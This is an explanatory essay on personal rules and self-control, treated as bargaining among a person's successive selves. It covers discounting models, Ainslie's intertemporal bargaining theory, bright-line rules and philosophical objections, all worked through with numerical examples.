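# Personal rules and self-reputation: self-control as an equilibrium among a person's successive selves

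## Successive selves and the problem of keeping a resolution

A personal rule is a rule of conduct that a person adopts for themselves and that no one else enforces. Diets and monthly savings targets are common examples. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) also gives the examples of resolving to smoke only after meals or to write five pages a day. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study such rules as part of the theory of self-control.

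On Sunday a woman resolves to drink no alcohol on weekday evenings, and she tells nobody. On Thursday evening there is a bottle in the kitchen and she would like a glass. Nobody will fine her or find out if she has one. She can also reasonably argue that one glass will do her no measurable harm and that she can go back to the rule on Friday. What could make her keep the resolution, when the only person who can enforce it is her Thursday self, who wants to break it?

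The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly, although each choice, taken alone, seems to serve them well. Much of the literature deals with such problems by dividing the person into temporal selves. A temporal self is the same agent at one moment of choice, treated as a separate player who cares about the future but controls only the present act. This is a modeling device and doesn't require believing that someone is literally a different person on Sunday and on Thursday.

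*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956), which began the formal study of the subject, compares a person choosing over time to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The oldest brother divides each year's proceeds. He cares about all the brothers, though not equally, and everyone knows that each year the oldest will die and the next oldest will take over. The brother in charge can put the estate in an irrevocable trust, or he can favour the people he likes while he is in control. A person choosing over time has roughly the same options.

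### Three ways to discount a delay

A person's successive selves disagree because of how people discount delayed rewards. A discount function gives the present value of a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D. In standard economics the function is exponential, V = A × δ^D, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra day of delay reduces the remaining value by the same proportion. Strotz proved that, where the discount depends on distance from the present, only this constant-rate form keeps plans consistent. A person then gives 1957 the same weight relative to 1958 whether they are deciding in 1956 or in 1957, so they have no reason to revise the plan when 1957 arrives.

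Experiments with animals and people suggested a different shape, the hyperbolic function V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the present value of a reward of size A, D is the delay and k measures impatience. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. With k = 1 per day, value falls at a rate of 100 per cent a day when the delay is zero, but at only about 17 per cent a day when the delay is five days.

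That flattening produces a preference reversal. Suppose k = 1 per day and a person can have 60 units of reward now or 100 tomorrow. She values the 60 at 60 and the 100 at 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. Five days earlier, when the rewards were five and six days away, she valued the smaller at 60/6 = 10 and the larger at 100/7 = 14.3, so she preferred to wait for the 100. She has learned nothing new since then, and the rewards have not changed. With these numbers, her preference switches half a day before the smaller reward arrives, which is when a resolution to wait becomes hard to keep.

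Economists mostly use a third form, because a true hyperbola is awkward to calculate with. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took it from a model of altruism between generations and called it quasi-hyperbolic. Immediate rewards count in full, and rewards one, two and three periods away have weights βδ, βδ² and βδ³. The δ represents ordinary long-run patience, while β, a number below 1, reduces the weight of all future rewards by the same proportion. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, coined the term present bias for the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, which makes a later self reverse what an earlier self preferred.

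The table puts the two rewards through all three functions, with numbers that make the choice on the day identical.

| Function | Value of A after delay D | On the day: 60 now, 100 tomorrow | Five days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | A × δ^D | 60 against 50 | 1.9 against 1.6 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | A/(1 + kD) | 60 against 50 | 10 against 14.3 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | A if D = 0, otherwise A × βδ^D | 60 against 50 | 30 against 50 |

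The exponential discounter in the first row is extremely impatient, but she is already impatient on Sunday, so she never makes the resolution and cannot break it.

Experiments can distinguish between the two lower rows. Under the quasi-hyperbolic form, a preference flips only when the smaller reward becomes immediate. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, points to reversals in which neither reward is immediate. Some subjects preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but when the experimenters pushed both dates back by three years, many of the same people no longer chose the $50. A hyperbola gives this result whenever k is above 1 per year. The quasi-hyperbolic form with a fixed β and δ cannot, because β reduces the value of all four sums by the same proportion. Ainslie takes such cases as a reason to return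 to the pure hyperbola. Either form will do for most of what follows, and the game-theoretic models use β because they can be solved that way.

### How good is the evidence for reversals?

Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, grants that when investigators looked at individual differences in adults' financial choices, exponential curves fitted about half of the subjects better than hyperbolic ones. He cites two studies. *Risk Preferences, Time Preferences, and Smoking Behavior* (Harrison, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with student smokers and non-smokers in Cape Town, designed so that honest answers paid best. *Mixture models of delay discounting and smoking behavior* covers 1,205 current smokers, ex-smokers and people who had never smoked, each of whom answered 27 questions about smaller and larger rewards. In the second study, a model that let both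 curves generate the data assigned roughly 50 per cent of choices to each, which is a weaker finding than a population split into two groups. The same study found that smokers discounted more steeply than people who had never smoked but were no more likely to discount hyperbolically, so steep discounting need not go with inconsistency over time.

Ainslie answers that the consistent adults presumably grew out of children who discounted hyperbolically, and that they learned techniques to compensate. Strotz had similarly guessed that most people are born with the inconsistent kind of discount function, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they had the consistent kind. This reply is plausible but also convenient, because someone who keeps a good personal rule about money and someone who never felt the pull of the early payment will give identical answers on a questionnaire.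 In his *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie notes that none of 26 commentators seemed to dispute hyperbolic discounting, but commentators' opinions are not data. Money is also a doubtful stand-in for a glass of wine, because few people consume a payment at the moment they receive it.

The theory of personal rules requires only that some people, in some situations, reverse their preferences in a predictable way, not that everyone is a hyperbolic discounter. There is decent evidence for such reversals. Experimenters have found them in people and in pigeons as the smaller reward draws near. Pigeons will also peck a key whose only effect is to prevent them from being offered the choice later.

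### Seeing it coming

People differ in whether they expect their own reversals. A sophisticated self knows exactly what later selves will prefer, while a naive self wrongly assumes each time that they will share her present preferences. Strotz gave examples of naive resolutions, such as a sentence that begins "I resolve, starting next" and a decision to give up drinking after the weekend. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that real people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. Some people pay to stay at a clinic, which would be pointless if they trusted their later selves. Yet people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will manage it tomorrow.

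Foresight helps with unpleasant jobs, because a sophisticated person knows that a task put off today will probably be put off tomorrow as well, but it can make temptations harder to resist. Suppose a bottle of wine would give pleasure worth 10 this week, 16 next week, 26 in the third week and 42 in the fourth, and its owner has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. If she is naive, she compares 10 now with half of 42, which is 21, and waits. In the second week she compares 16 with 21 and waits again. In the third week she opens it, because 26 is more than 21. If she is sophisticated, she knows in advance that she would open it in the third week. In the second week she would therefore compare 16 with half of 26, or 13, and open it then. Knowing that too, she compares 10 with half of 16 in the first week and opens the bottle at once.

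O'Donoghue and Rabin describe this as unwinding. Because she knows she will give in at the end, she gives in slightly earlier, and then earlier still. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, a survey of the mathematics, warn that there is no agreed standard for ranking naive and sophisticated conduct, since the selves disagree about what counts as better. In the wine example, though, even the first week's self does worse by her own biased valuation. The 26 that her naive counterpart gets in week three is worth 13 to her now, and she settles for 10. Because she correctly expects her later selves to give in, she has a reason to indulge today. To do better, she needs a way to change what they will do.

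### Locks and rules

The obvious way is to take the choice out of their hands. Outside commitment, which Strotz called precommitment, means removing future options or attaching a penalty to them. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. A drinker can check into a clinic, and a saver can join a Christmas club, a scheme that holds deposits until December at a poor rate of interest. Laibson modelled the saver's version with an asset that takes one period to sell, so that today's self cannot spend it today. He pointed out that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 was illiquid in some such way, in pensions, houses and the like. (People have other reasons to own a house, as he acknowledged.)

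Outside commitment has limits. Strotz thought that people used it less than one would expect because the future is uncertain and a binding commitment stops them from changing course even when they have good reason to. Contracts can also be hard to enforce. Suppose the woman signs a contract to pay a friend a large sum if she drinks on a weekday. Laibson notes that American courts generally refuse to enforce such a pure penalty, because the friend loses nothing when she breaks her word. Tomorrow's self can also always ask the friend to cancel the contract.

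A person who relies on a personal rule against drinking still has the bottle in her kitchen, and must resist while she is tempted and free to give in. Ainslie distinguishes two ways of doing this. In suppression, she keeps her attention off the drink and avoids reconsidering her choice. In resolve, she reconsiders it and finds that more than one drink is at stake. Personal rules fall under resolve, which makes them hard to explain, because she has to reconsider the choice just when the drink is most attractive and still keep the rule.

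Personal rules are nonetheless common. In a survey cited by Bénabou and Tirole, 37 per cent of the American pension fund members questioned set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45 per cent of those said they would otherwise spend much more. Poorer households often keep rent and food money in separate envelopes, though nothing stops them from taking money from the wrong one. Some New York cab drivers seem to work until they reach a daily earnings target, perhaps to stop themselves from quitting early, although a later study disputes this pattern. If that is the target's purpose, we still need to explain why a tired driver, alone in the cab on a slow day, would stick to it instead of going home.

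### A game with one person in it

Economists model the problem as a game in which each temporal self is a player. The selves' strategies form an equilibrium if no self can gain by changing only her own. If keeping a rule is an equilibrium, the rule needs no enforcer, because each self has her own reason to keep it.

A rule against drinking can fail this test. Suppose a drink on any evening gives immediate pleasure worth 60, and an evening without one gives benefits worth 100 the next day, again with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Tonight's self compares 60 with 50 and wants to drink. For any later evening, she compares 30 with 50 and wants that evening's self to abstain. Every self therefore wants the others to keep the rule. But if drinking tonight has no effect on what later selves do, each of them drinks, and Sunday's resolution was only a bad forecast. By her own reckoning, abstaining tonight would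 leave her 10 worse off, while abstaining tomorrow would leave her 20 better off. She would therefore abstain tonight if doing so ensured that she abstained tomorrow.

Whether anything can connect them depends partly on which kind of equilibrium one allows, and the later arguments use three.

- In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player gains by departing from the plan after any history of play, even a history that the plan itself would never produce, so empty threats drop out.
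- A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect one in which players respond only to those parts of the past that still affect what they can do or gain.
- In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players are unsure of something that matters, draw conclusions about it from what they see others do, and act as well as they can on those beliefs.

Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, sum up the Markov idea as "bygones are bygones", which undermines the resolution of the woman in the kitchen. If drinking on Thursday doesn't change Friday's payoffs, Friday's self must ignore it, and every evening's self drinks. Subgame perfection is more permissive. If no evening is known to be the last, Friday's self may drink because Thursday's did, and Thursday's self may abstain to prevent that. In the perfect Bayesian case, she doesn't know how strong her will is, and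 whether she drinks is evidence about it. Bénabou and Tirole build their theory of self-reputation on that uncertainty. Ainslie's older account is less formal. In it, she treats tonight's choice as a test case for all similar choices, so a whole series of evenings is at stake.

Arguments and models like these can show that a rule without an enforcer is possible, and under what conditions, but not whether people actually keep rules this way. Laboratory experiments can test whether people become more patient when they see a choice as one of a linked series, although the stakes are usually small sums over a few weeks. Diaries and clinical follow-ups cover real drinking and smoking, and can track what happens in the hours and days after a lapse (a single breach of the rule). However, the people who blame themselves most for a lapse may have been in more trouble to begin with. Some AI systems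 carry a record from one episode (a separate run of a task or conversation) to the next. An experimenter can change only the record of past conduct and observe what the system does next, which nobody can do with a drinker.

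## The argument from reflection: how one choice becomes a test of all later ones

The woman in the kitchen can keep her rule without a lock if abstaining tonight makes her later selves more likely to abstain. Ainslie calls his theory of how this could happen intertemporal bargaining. Her successive selves can reach a kind of truce because each takes her own choice as a sign of what the others will do. He set out the theory in *Picoeconomics* (1992) and developed it in *Breakdown of Will* (Ainslie, 2001).

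According to Ainslie's *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (2009), the theory needs two conditions. First, the discounted values of the rewards in a series must be roughly additive. Second, a person's expectation of getting the whole series must depend on what she chooses now, although nothing physically commits her.

### Adding up a series

Take the earlier choice between 60 units of reward now and 100 tomorrow, and the same person, who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day. The 60 could be the pleasure of drinking tonight and the 100 the benefits of a sober evening. Offered the pair once, she takes the 60. Suppose instead that it comes up every five days, five times in all, and that she has to settle all five choices today. The present values are:

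- always indulging: 60/1 + 60/6 + 60/11 + 60/16 + 60/21 = 82.1
- always waiting: 100/2 + 100/7 + 100/12 + 100/17 + 100/22 = 83.0

Waiting is worth about 1 more in total. With only four pairs it would be worth less, 78.5 against 79.2. To her, 60 today is still worth 10 more than 100 tomorrow. But the four later pairs are far enough away that she prefers the larger reward, and together they favour waiting by 11.

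Choosing between whole series, or valuing them as wholes, is called bundling. It doesn't change an exponential discounter's choice. With δ = 0.5 per day, five days of delay divide the value of both rewards by 32, so the ratio between them is six to five in favor of indulging in every pair. Over five pairs, indulging totals 61.9 and waiting totals 51.6, and adding more pairs can't reverse the preference because it is the same in each one.

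Ainslie argues that the economists' quasi-hyperbolic curve hardly produces the effect either. He compares the value of four 10-unit rewards, spaced ten time units apart, on a hyperbolic and a quasi-hyperbolic curve that both give the nearest reward a present value of 1. On the hyperbolic curve, the four together are worth 2.15, and ten would be worth 3.08. On the quasi-hyperbolic curve, four are worth 1.11, and ten are worth almost exactly the same, because the distant rewards are discounted to nearly nothing.

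That comparison depends on a steep long-run discount rate. With the earlier values, β = 0.5 and δ = 1, two pairs are enough to favor waiting, since waiting both times is worth 100 and indulging both times is worth 90. If δ is 0.8 per day, though, indulging today gains 20, and even an endless series of later pairs adds less than 5 to the case for waiting. So bundling works on a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who is already patient about distant rewards. Ainslie answers that a theory of self-control shouldn't take that patience for granted, because he thinks people have to learn it. His answer is fair, but it makes his objection to the economists more about where patience comes from than about whether their curve permits bundling.

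### The loophole

Students and rats became more patient when experimenters made them choose for a whole series at once. But the woman in the kitchen is choosing only for tonight, so she can also plan to drink now and abstain on the four later occasions. Her present self values this plan at 60 + 100/7 + 100/12 + 100/17 + 100/22 = 93.0, which is more than either of the series she was comparing.

O'Donoghue and Rabin expected their procrastinators to reason this way. But the plan looks equally good to the self in charge five days later. If every self follows it, the woman drinks every time and gets the series worth 82.1, which even tonight's self likes less than the patient one, worth 83.0. Knowing this doesn't help her, because she isn't choosing either series tonight. As Ainslie observes, people would have little trouble with impulses if making a resolution were enough.

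### Tonight as a test case

Ainslie compares a person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the original dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. When the same two people play repeatedly, each may keep quiet for fear that the other will retaliate next time.

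In Ainslie's version, a loss of confidence replaces retaliation as the deterrent, because Friday's self can't retaliate against Thursday's, who is gone. If Thursday's self drinks, Friday's self has less reason to expect lasting sobriety, and so less reason to give up her own drink for the sake of it. On this account, a recovering alcoholic avoids the first drink because it would make her future sobriety less credible, and without that prospect she has little reason to stay sober now.

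Tonight's choice is then a test case, one that she takes as evidence of how she will choose in all similar cases. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, point out that what someone does about a temptation today is her best guide to what she will do about a similar one later. They add that seeing a choice as a test makes it more of a test. The woman learns little about herself from a glass she drinks absent-mindedly, but much more from one she drinks after telling herself that this evening will show whether she can keep the rule.

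Suppose for simplicity that her later selves will either all wait or all indulge. Let p be the chance that they wait if she abstains tonight, and q the chance that they wait if she drinks. Drinking gains her 10 now. Seen from tonight, the four later occasions are worth 11.0 more to her if she waits on them than if she indulges, so drinking also reduces their expected value by (p − q) × 11.0. She abstains only if p − q, the amount by which a lapse would reduce her confidence in her later selves, is greater than 10/11.0, or about 0.91.

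| Pairs in the series | Always wait | Always indulge | Indulge today, wait ever after | Fall in the chance of later patience that deters a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | none is large enough |
| 4 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 88.5 | none is large enough |
| 5 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 93.0 | 91 percentage points |
| 10 | 97.1 | 90.7 | 107.1 | 61 percentage points |
| 20 | 111.0 | 99.2 | 121.0 | 46 percentage points |

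With five pairs, a single drink would have to take her from near certainty that she will stay sober to near certainty that she won't, which is hard to believe. With twenty pairs, her confidence would still have to fall a lot, but that is no longer absurd. The total keeps growing as the series lengthens because the tail of a hyperbola is so flat, so in principle a long enough series would make even a small loss of confidence matter.

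She also can't lose confidence she doesn't have. If she gives herself only an even chance of staying sober, a drink can lower her confidence by at most 50 percentage points, and that deters her only if the series has at least sixteen pairs and the drink destroys all the confidence she has left. A person who has broken many resolutions therefore has little to put at stake. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, describes the extreme case as a kind of bankruptcy, in which an addict has tried and spoiled every reason she can think of to believe that abstaining now would lead to lasting sobriety. Groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous advise resolving to stay sober for only one day at a time, which he interprets as a way to restart the bargaining when trust is low. By the arithmetic above, such a short promise also puts less at stake, but it may be the only one she can believe.

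### Does anyone reason like this?

Ainslie concedes that direct evidence is hard to get, because the process consists of a person's changing interpretation of her own choices. He relies heavily on a thought experiment that he and Monterosso published in 1999. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse the cigarette, since refusing would achieve nothing. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, she still has no reason to refuse, because one cigarette will do her no noticeable harm.

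In both cases p equals q, so nothing offsets the 10 units that she gains by smoking. Abstaining is worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt. Ainslie concludes that today's cigarette matters to her as a precedent, because its physical effects are too small to explain why she would struggle over it. (Philosophers dispute whether an act that is merely evidence of later conduct can give anyone a reason to choose differently.)

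The example makes the reasoning look natural, but it doesn't show that smokers reason this way. Asked by researchers about their will, people usually describe it as something that can't be broken down further, and Ainslie reports that they seldom mention test cases unless a thought experiment prompts them. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of the 2001 book, he admitted that if bundling is central to how people form intentions, "it has gotten amazingly little recognition." His explanation is that people can bargain in this way without putting the rule into words. Someone may have only a vague sense that if she skips her run today she will probably skip it tomorrow. This seems true of ordinary life, but it makes the theory hard to check by asking people.

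### Which choices count as the same

So far the later choices have been exact copies of tonight's, but real evenings differ. If the woman can find a reason why drinking tonight is no evidence of what she will do on other nights, she can have the drink and still expect the same patience from herself later. Suppose there are ten pairs and she drinks on an occasion so unusual that her chance of later patience falls by only 5 percentage points. She loses 0.8 units and gains 10, so she drinks, and by her own standards she is right to.

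Ainslie describes people trying out reasons for making an exception on themselves, often quickly, to see which they will believe. They may believe "Today is special." An alcoholic can tell herself that a drink on New Year's Eve wouldn't change what she expects of the rest of the year, but she could say the same of her birthday, a friend's birthday, and then Saturdays. An exception is safe only if she can tell it apart from the excuses that will be available next week. She also has to guess how she will see it afterwards, since a later self may decide that she was fooling herself and count the evening as a lapse. On this view, how tempting something is depends less on how near it is than on how good her excuse is, and Ainslie thinks that many cravings begin when a person finds a loophole.

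This explains the advantage of a bright line, a boundary so clear that nobody can cross it and still claim to have kept the rule. If the woman had resolved to drink sensibly, a third glass would be only a little less sensible than a second. It might lower her confidence by 10 points, a loss of 1.6 units with ten pairs. If the glass brings her anything like the 10 units in the example, she will pour it, and she will then face the same choice about a fourth. No single glass lowers her confidence enough to deter her. A rule of no alcohol on weekdays avoids this problem because the first sip breaks it.

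Drinkers and smokers can draw a clear line between some and none, but dieters and spendthrifts must eat some food and spend some money, and any particular diet or budget looks replaceable. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while 5 per cent of overweight dieters kept their weight down in the long term. His theory predicts this order. But the figures come from separate studies of different groups, and dieters also face hunger, which gets worse the more they succeed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from having a clear line.

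Ainslie makes a similar comparison between countries. Governments can bargain over tariffs and make small concessions without losing all trust in one another, but they treat any use of nuclear weapons as breaking a restraint that they might not be able to restore. When Alcoholics Anonymous tells members to admit that they are helpless against drink, Ainslie interprets this as telling them to treat alcohol the way governments treat nuclear weapons. Such a member has stopped negotiating exceptions, because they have always led her to lose control, but she still has her whole sobriety at stake in each choice.

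People have the most to lose by breaking a rule when it becomes part of their character. Someone who thinks "I am not the kind of person who cheats a friend" has a lot at stake whenever she could cheat one, and a single breach would hurt her that much more.

### Resolve without looking away

Resolve works by treating each choice as a test case for later ones, while suppression relies on not looking at the temptation. Similarly, a faction in a legislature can try to save an unpopular measure by attaching it to a larger bill that has more support, or by not letting its opponents speak.

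The woman can suppress the urge for a while by putting the bottle away and thinking about something else. But sooner or later she will ask whether the effort is worthwhile, and then she is weighing the drink again. Suppression also doesn't explain how someone can reconsider her plan in the middle of a temptation and still keep it. Ainslie quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that in an effortful decision "both alternatives are steadily held in view."

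Much of the experimental work on willpower has dealt with suppression. Some social psychologists proposed that self-control resembles a muscle, since people who had worked on one unpleasant task gave up sooner on the next. Later work found that merely expecting an unpleasant task had the same effect, which would be surprising if people were running out of strength. Replications that corrected for bias have also found a small effect or none. Ainslie suggests that willingness declines instead, because someone who has been good for a while, or expects to be, asks less of herself. He adds that such a muscle should be about equally strong against different temptations, but people often manage to quit smoking and fail to stop overeating.

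He expects resolve to take little effort when the rule is secure. The more confident a recovering alcoholic is that she won't drink, the easier she finds it not to. Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining takes little effort. Resolve takes more effort when the rule is open to argument, because a person then has to examine each excuse and worry about being wrong.

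Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction between resolve and suppression but deny that resolve is ever effortless. They argue that the supposed examples are habits left behind by earlier acts of resolve. The Sabbath smokers fit either description, because someone who has observed the Sabbath since childhood may no longer be deciding anything on a Saturday, and an observer couldn't easily distinguish this from making the same decision every time without a struggle. Ainslie regards many good habits as settled bargains, so part of the disagreement is about what to call the settled stage. One sign that a habit still rests on a bargain is that a few unexcused lapses can end it, however many times the person has kept to it. An ordinary habit, such as taking the same route to work, isn't threatened by a couple of exceptions.

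### What a strong will costs

An exponential discounter would not need test cases and would avoid the harm of relying on them. Ainslie and Monterosso think that for some people this harm outweighs the benefits of willpower.

Once a choice matters to someone mainly as a precedent, she stops paying attention to what she gets from it. A dieter asks whether a sandwich broke her diet rather than whether she was hungry or enjoyed it. If the rule is unclear, she may refuse far more food than her health requires, for fear of later deciding that she lapsed. Ainslie and Monterosso regard this legalism as the basis of the style of self-control that clinicians call compulsive.

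Rules also work best on things that a person can count. She can tell every evening whether she has kept to a budget, but it is hard to keep count of angry outbursts or good nights' sleep. Ainslie suggests that people can even adopt a rule of discounting money at a constant rate. But the most countable goal may not be the best one for a person. A miser keeps her rule about money so strictly that she misses good investments. Someone who makes it a rule never to be at the mercy of her feelings may end up unable to form close relationships. Such people sense that they will regret keeping their rules, but they fear that if they relaxed them they would give way to impulse altogether.

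A lapse is more harmful to someone with a rule than to someone without one, because it lowers the expectations on which the rule depends. Clinicians use the term "abstinence violation effect" for the collapse that can follow. A lapse also gives the person a reason not to notice it. Not noticing lets her go on indulging, which is her short-term interest, and protects the rule's credibility, which is part of her long-term interest. Ainslie and Monterosso compare her to a country that threatened war if a certain event occurred and would now rather not see that it has. They think this is how money disappears despite a strict budget.

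If she can't overlook the lapse, she can limit the damage by putting it in a separate category. Suppose the woman keeps her rule at home but has drunk at three parties in a row. If she regards all evenings as alike, those lapses also weaken her confidence that she will abstain at home. She can restore that confidence by deciding that she just can't resist drink at parties. But then she expects to drink at later parties whatever she does at this one. She has less reason to abstain, so drink is harder to resist at the next party than it was at the last.

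Ainslie and Monterosso describe people who decide that they can't help panicking when they speak in public, losing their temper with incompetent clerks, or finishing a doughnut binge once they have started. If the area where they have given up is serious enough, clinicians call it a symptom, such as a phobia or a dependence on some substance. Unlike the muscle theory, this account explains why a person with good self-control in most of her life can fail every time in one setting. A sceptic could reply that public speaking is simply more frightening for some people than for others. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether people gave up before or after they began failing regularly, which the clinical examples don't show.

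They even suggest that regular lapses can serve a person's long-term interest if her rules have become too strict. An alcoholic who is rigid and joyless when sober may, without admitting it, keep alternating between binges and sobriety because the binges supply something her rules exclude. This is an interpretation of what clinicians say about their patients, and a patient might equally use it as an excuse.

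### Determined but hard to predict

Because each choice depends on what the person expects of herself, and her expectations depend on her choices, Ainslie concludes that nobody, including the person herself, can predict a choice from her prior incentives alone. The earlier figures show how this might happen. With ten pairs, a woman who thinks that one drink would cut her chance of staying sober from 90 per cent to 30 will drink, because a fall of 60 points isn't quite enough to deter her. If she thought it would cut the chance to 28 per cent, she would abstain, even though the rewards and the discount rate are the same. The next day, her confidence rises further if she abstained or falls further if she drank.

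Small and apparently unrelated events can strengthen or weaken a person's self-control. Ainslie imagines a recovering alcoholic who notices that she is putting off a chore and takes this as a sign that her will is weaker than she thought. She may become stricter about drinking to prove herself wrong, or she may lose so much confidence that too little remains to deter her from drinking. He and Monterosso compare behaviour to the weather, which is fully determined by physical causes but can be predicted only a short way ahead. He thinks this also explains why people feel free when they choose. A person on a diet at a buffet has to judge whether her plate looks like a lapse, and the judgment itself changes what she wants to do, so she doesn't feel that she is merely responding to hunger.

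The arithmetic supports a modest version of this claim, that rewards, delays and discount rates don't settle what a person will do because her beliefs about her later selves matter too. The stronger version, that her choices would remain unpredictable even to someone who knew those beliefs, requires small differences in belief to grow regularly into large differences in conduct. Ainslie offers a comparison with chaotic systems and some plausible stories to support this, but no measurements.

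Ainslie suspects that economists have avoided his account of self-control because they want a model that gives one answer for each set of incentives. He also grants that the best evidence for it at present may be that it is simpler than its rivals. The theory is hard to refute with a single case because it allows the same person to drink or abstain under the same incentives, but its predictions about people in general can still be wrong. If Ainslie is right, people should on average be more patient when they see a choice as one of a long series, and should keep rules with clear boundaries more often than rules with vague ones.

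## Whether fear of setting a precedent is a reason to act

Ainslie's account assumes that a person has good reason to treat tonight's choice as a precedent. His main argument for this is a thought experiment in which an angel fixes how much a smoker will smoke in the future, regardless of what she does today. She then loses her reason to refuse today's cigarette, whether she is fated to keep smoking or to stop. Ainslie calls the example Monterosso's problem, after the psychologist John Monterosso, and adds that the result would be the same if the angel fixed her smoking at any level in between.

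The example shows that her reason to refuse depends on her later smoking. But the angel's guarantee removes every effect today's cigarette could have on later ones. If the cigarette mattered only because nicotine would revive her craving and make her smoke tomorrow, the guarantee would still leave her with no reason to refuse. To conclude that the cigarette matters as a precedent, Ainslie also has to assume that its physical effect on her later smoking is small. Experiments with alcohol give him some support, though nicotine may be different. In those experiments, drinkers' craving depended on whether they believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they had.

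In a commentary printed with Ainslie's 2021 article, the psychologists Bulley and Schacter question his claim that people can bargain with themselves without putting it into words. They imagine an experiment in which people refuse a piece of chocolate only because they think even one piece does too much damage. They worry that Ainslie could still say these people were unknowingly bargaining with their later selves, so that no finding would count against his theory. Ainslie replies that a person doesn't have to picture her future failures and only has to notice that giving in now makes giving in later more likely, which makes his theory more plausible but doesn't make it easier to test.

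### Evidence or cause

Suppose a different angel gives the smoker a sealed envelope that states how much she will smoke for the rest of her life. The angel wrote it after studying the smoker's character, and nothing the smoker does now can change it. The angel adds that people who refuse the cigarette nearly always find "never again" in their envelopes. Refusing would then be good news about the smoker's future, but it wouldn't improve that future. The main philosophical objection to Ainslie is that if a choice only reveals a fixed disposition, abstaining changes a person's evidence about her disposition but not the disposition itself.

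Philosophers know this structure from Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if she predicts that you will take the closed box alone. You then choose to take either the closed box or both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. But the money is already in place when you choose, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. Evidential decision theorists take one box because they judge an act by what it indicates, while causal decision theorists take both because they judge an act by what it causes.

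Ainslie doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the forecast that matters is one the drinker makes after her choice. Suppose that Friday's self has twenty evenings ahead of her, with the same rewards as before, and expects to drink on all the later ones if she drinks tonight. Drinking tonight gains her 10 units, and staying sober on the later evenings is worth 21.8. She therefore abstains only if she gives herself more than a 46 per cent chance of staying sober afterwards. If Thursday's self abstained, she puts that chance at 60 per cent and abstains. If Thursday's self drank, she puts it at 30 per cent and drinks. Her tastes and the rewards are the same in both cases, so Thursday's choice affected Friday's by changing her forecast.

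Ainslie thinks many half-voluntary processes work like this. People panic, get angry or fall asleep more readily when they notice signs that they have already begun to. In another of the commentaries, *When will's wont wants wanting*, Dayan (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning theory. An agent that plans with an internal model of the world can include its own later choices in the model, so it can work out that defecting now makes the long-term reward less likely.

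However, the reply works only for the causal part of the link. Suppose the woman knows of many others who faced twenty such evenings. Of those who abstained on the first, 90 per cent stayed sober, against 30 per cent of those who drank. If abstaining caused the whole gap of 60 points, it would be worth 13.1 units to her, more than the 10 she would gain by drinking. But if half of the gap exists because women with stronger wills were more likely to abstain on the first evening, abstaining would raise her own chance of staying sober by only 30 points. That is worth 6.5 units, so she should drink. Someone who counts the whole gap makes the mistake that the objection describes.

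Ainslie has demonstrated the causal part with a game for a roomful of people. Each player in turn either takes a dollar or adds ten cents to everyone's total, including her own. He says adding the ten cents is worthwhile if and only if a player expects later players to do the same. But a player who expects them to add theirs whatever she does should take the dollar and collect their dimes as well. By adding ten cents she gives up 90 cents, so she gains only if more than nine later players add theirs because she did. The players are separate people with no shared disposition for her choice to reveal, so she can gain only by influencing them.

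The drinker's fear is reasonable if a lapse would lower her later self's confidence. A lapse should lower it if she doesn't know how strong her will is, because she learns something about her will from the lapse. If she already knows, her confidence falls only because she expects her later selves to treat the lapse as the end of the rule. Game theorists have modelled both cases.

### Abstaining in order to look strong

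A second objection is that if the woman abstains only so that she will think well of her willpower tomorrow, she seems to be manufacturing evidence, which she should then discount. Ainslie quotes a similar case from the philosopher J. M. Russell, in which a passenger who fears he is getting seasick follows the advice to keep his eyes on the horizon. Looking at it in desperation won't help, so Russell concludes that "To become well I must pretend I am well."

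Discounting weakens the evidence but doesn't necessarily destroy it. Suppose that fifty of a hundred women have strong wills and fifty have weak ones, that none knows which kind she is, and that the strong ones always abstain. If ten of the weak ones also abstain, then fifty of the sixty abstainers are strong, so an abstainer can be 83 per cent confident that her will is strong. Now suppose the weak ones realize that abstaining makes them look strong, and thirty of them abstain instead of ten. Fifty of the eighty abstainers are then strong, and confidence falls to 63 per cent. This figure allows for the pretence and is still higher than the 50 per cent she started with.

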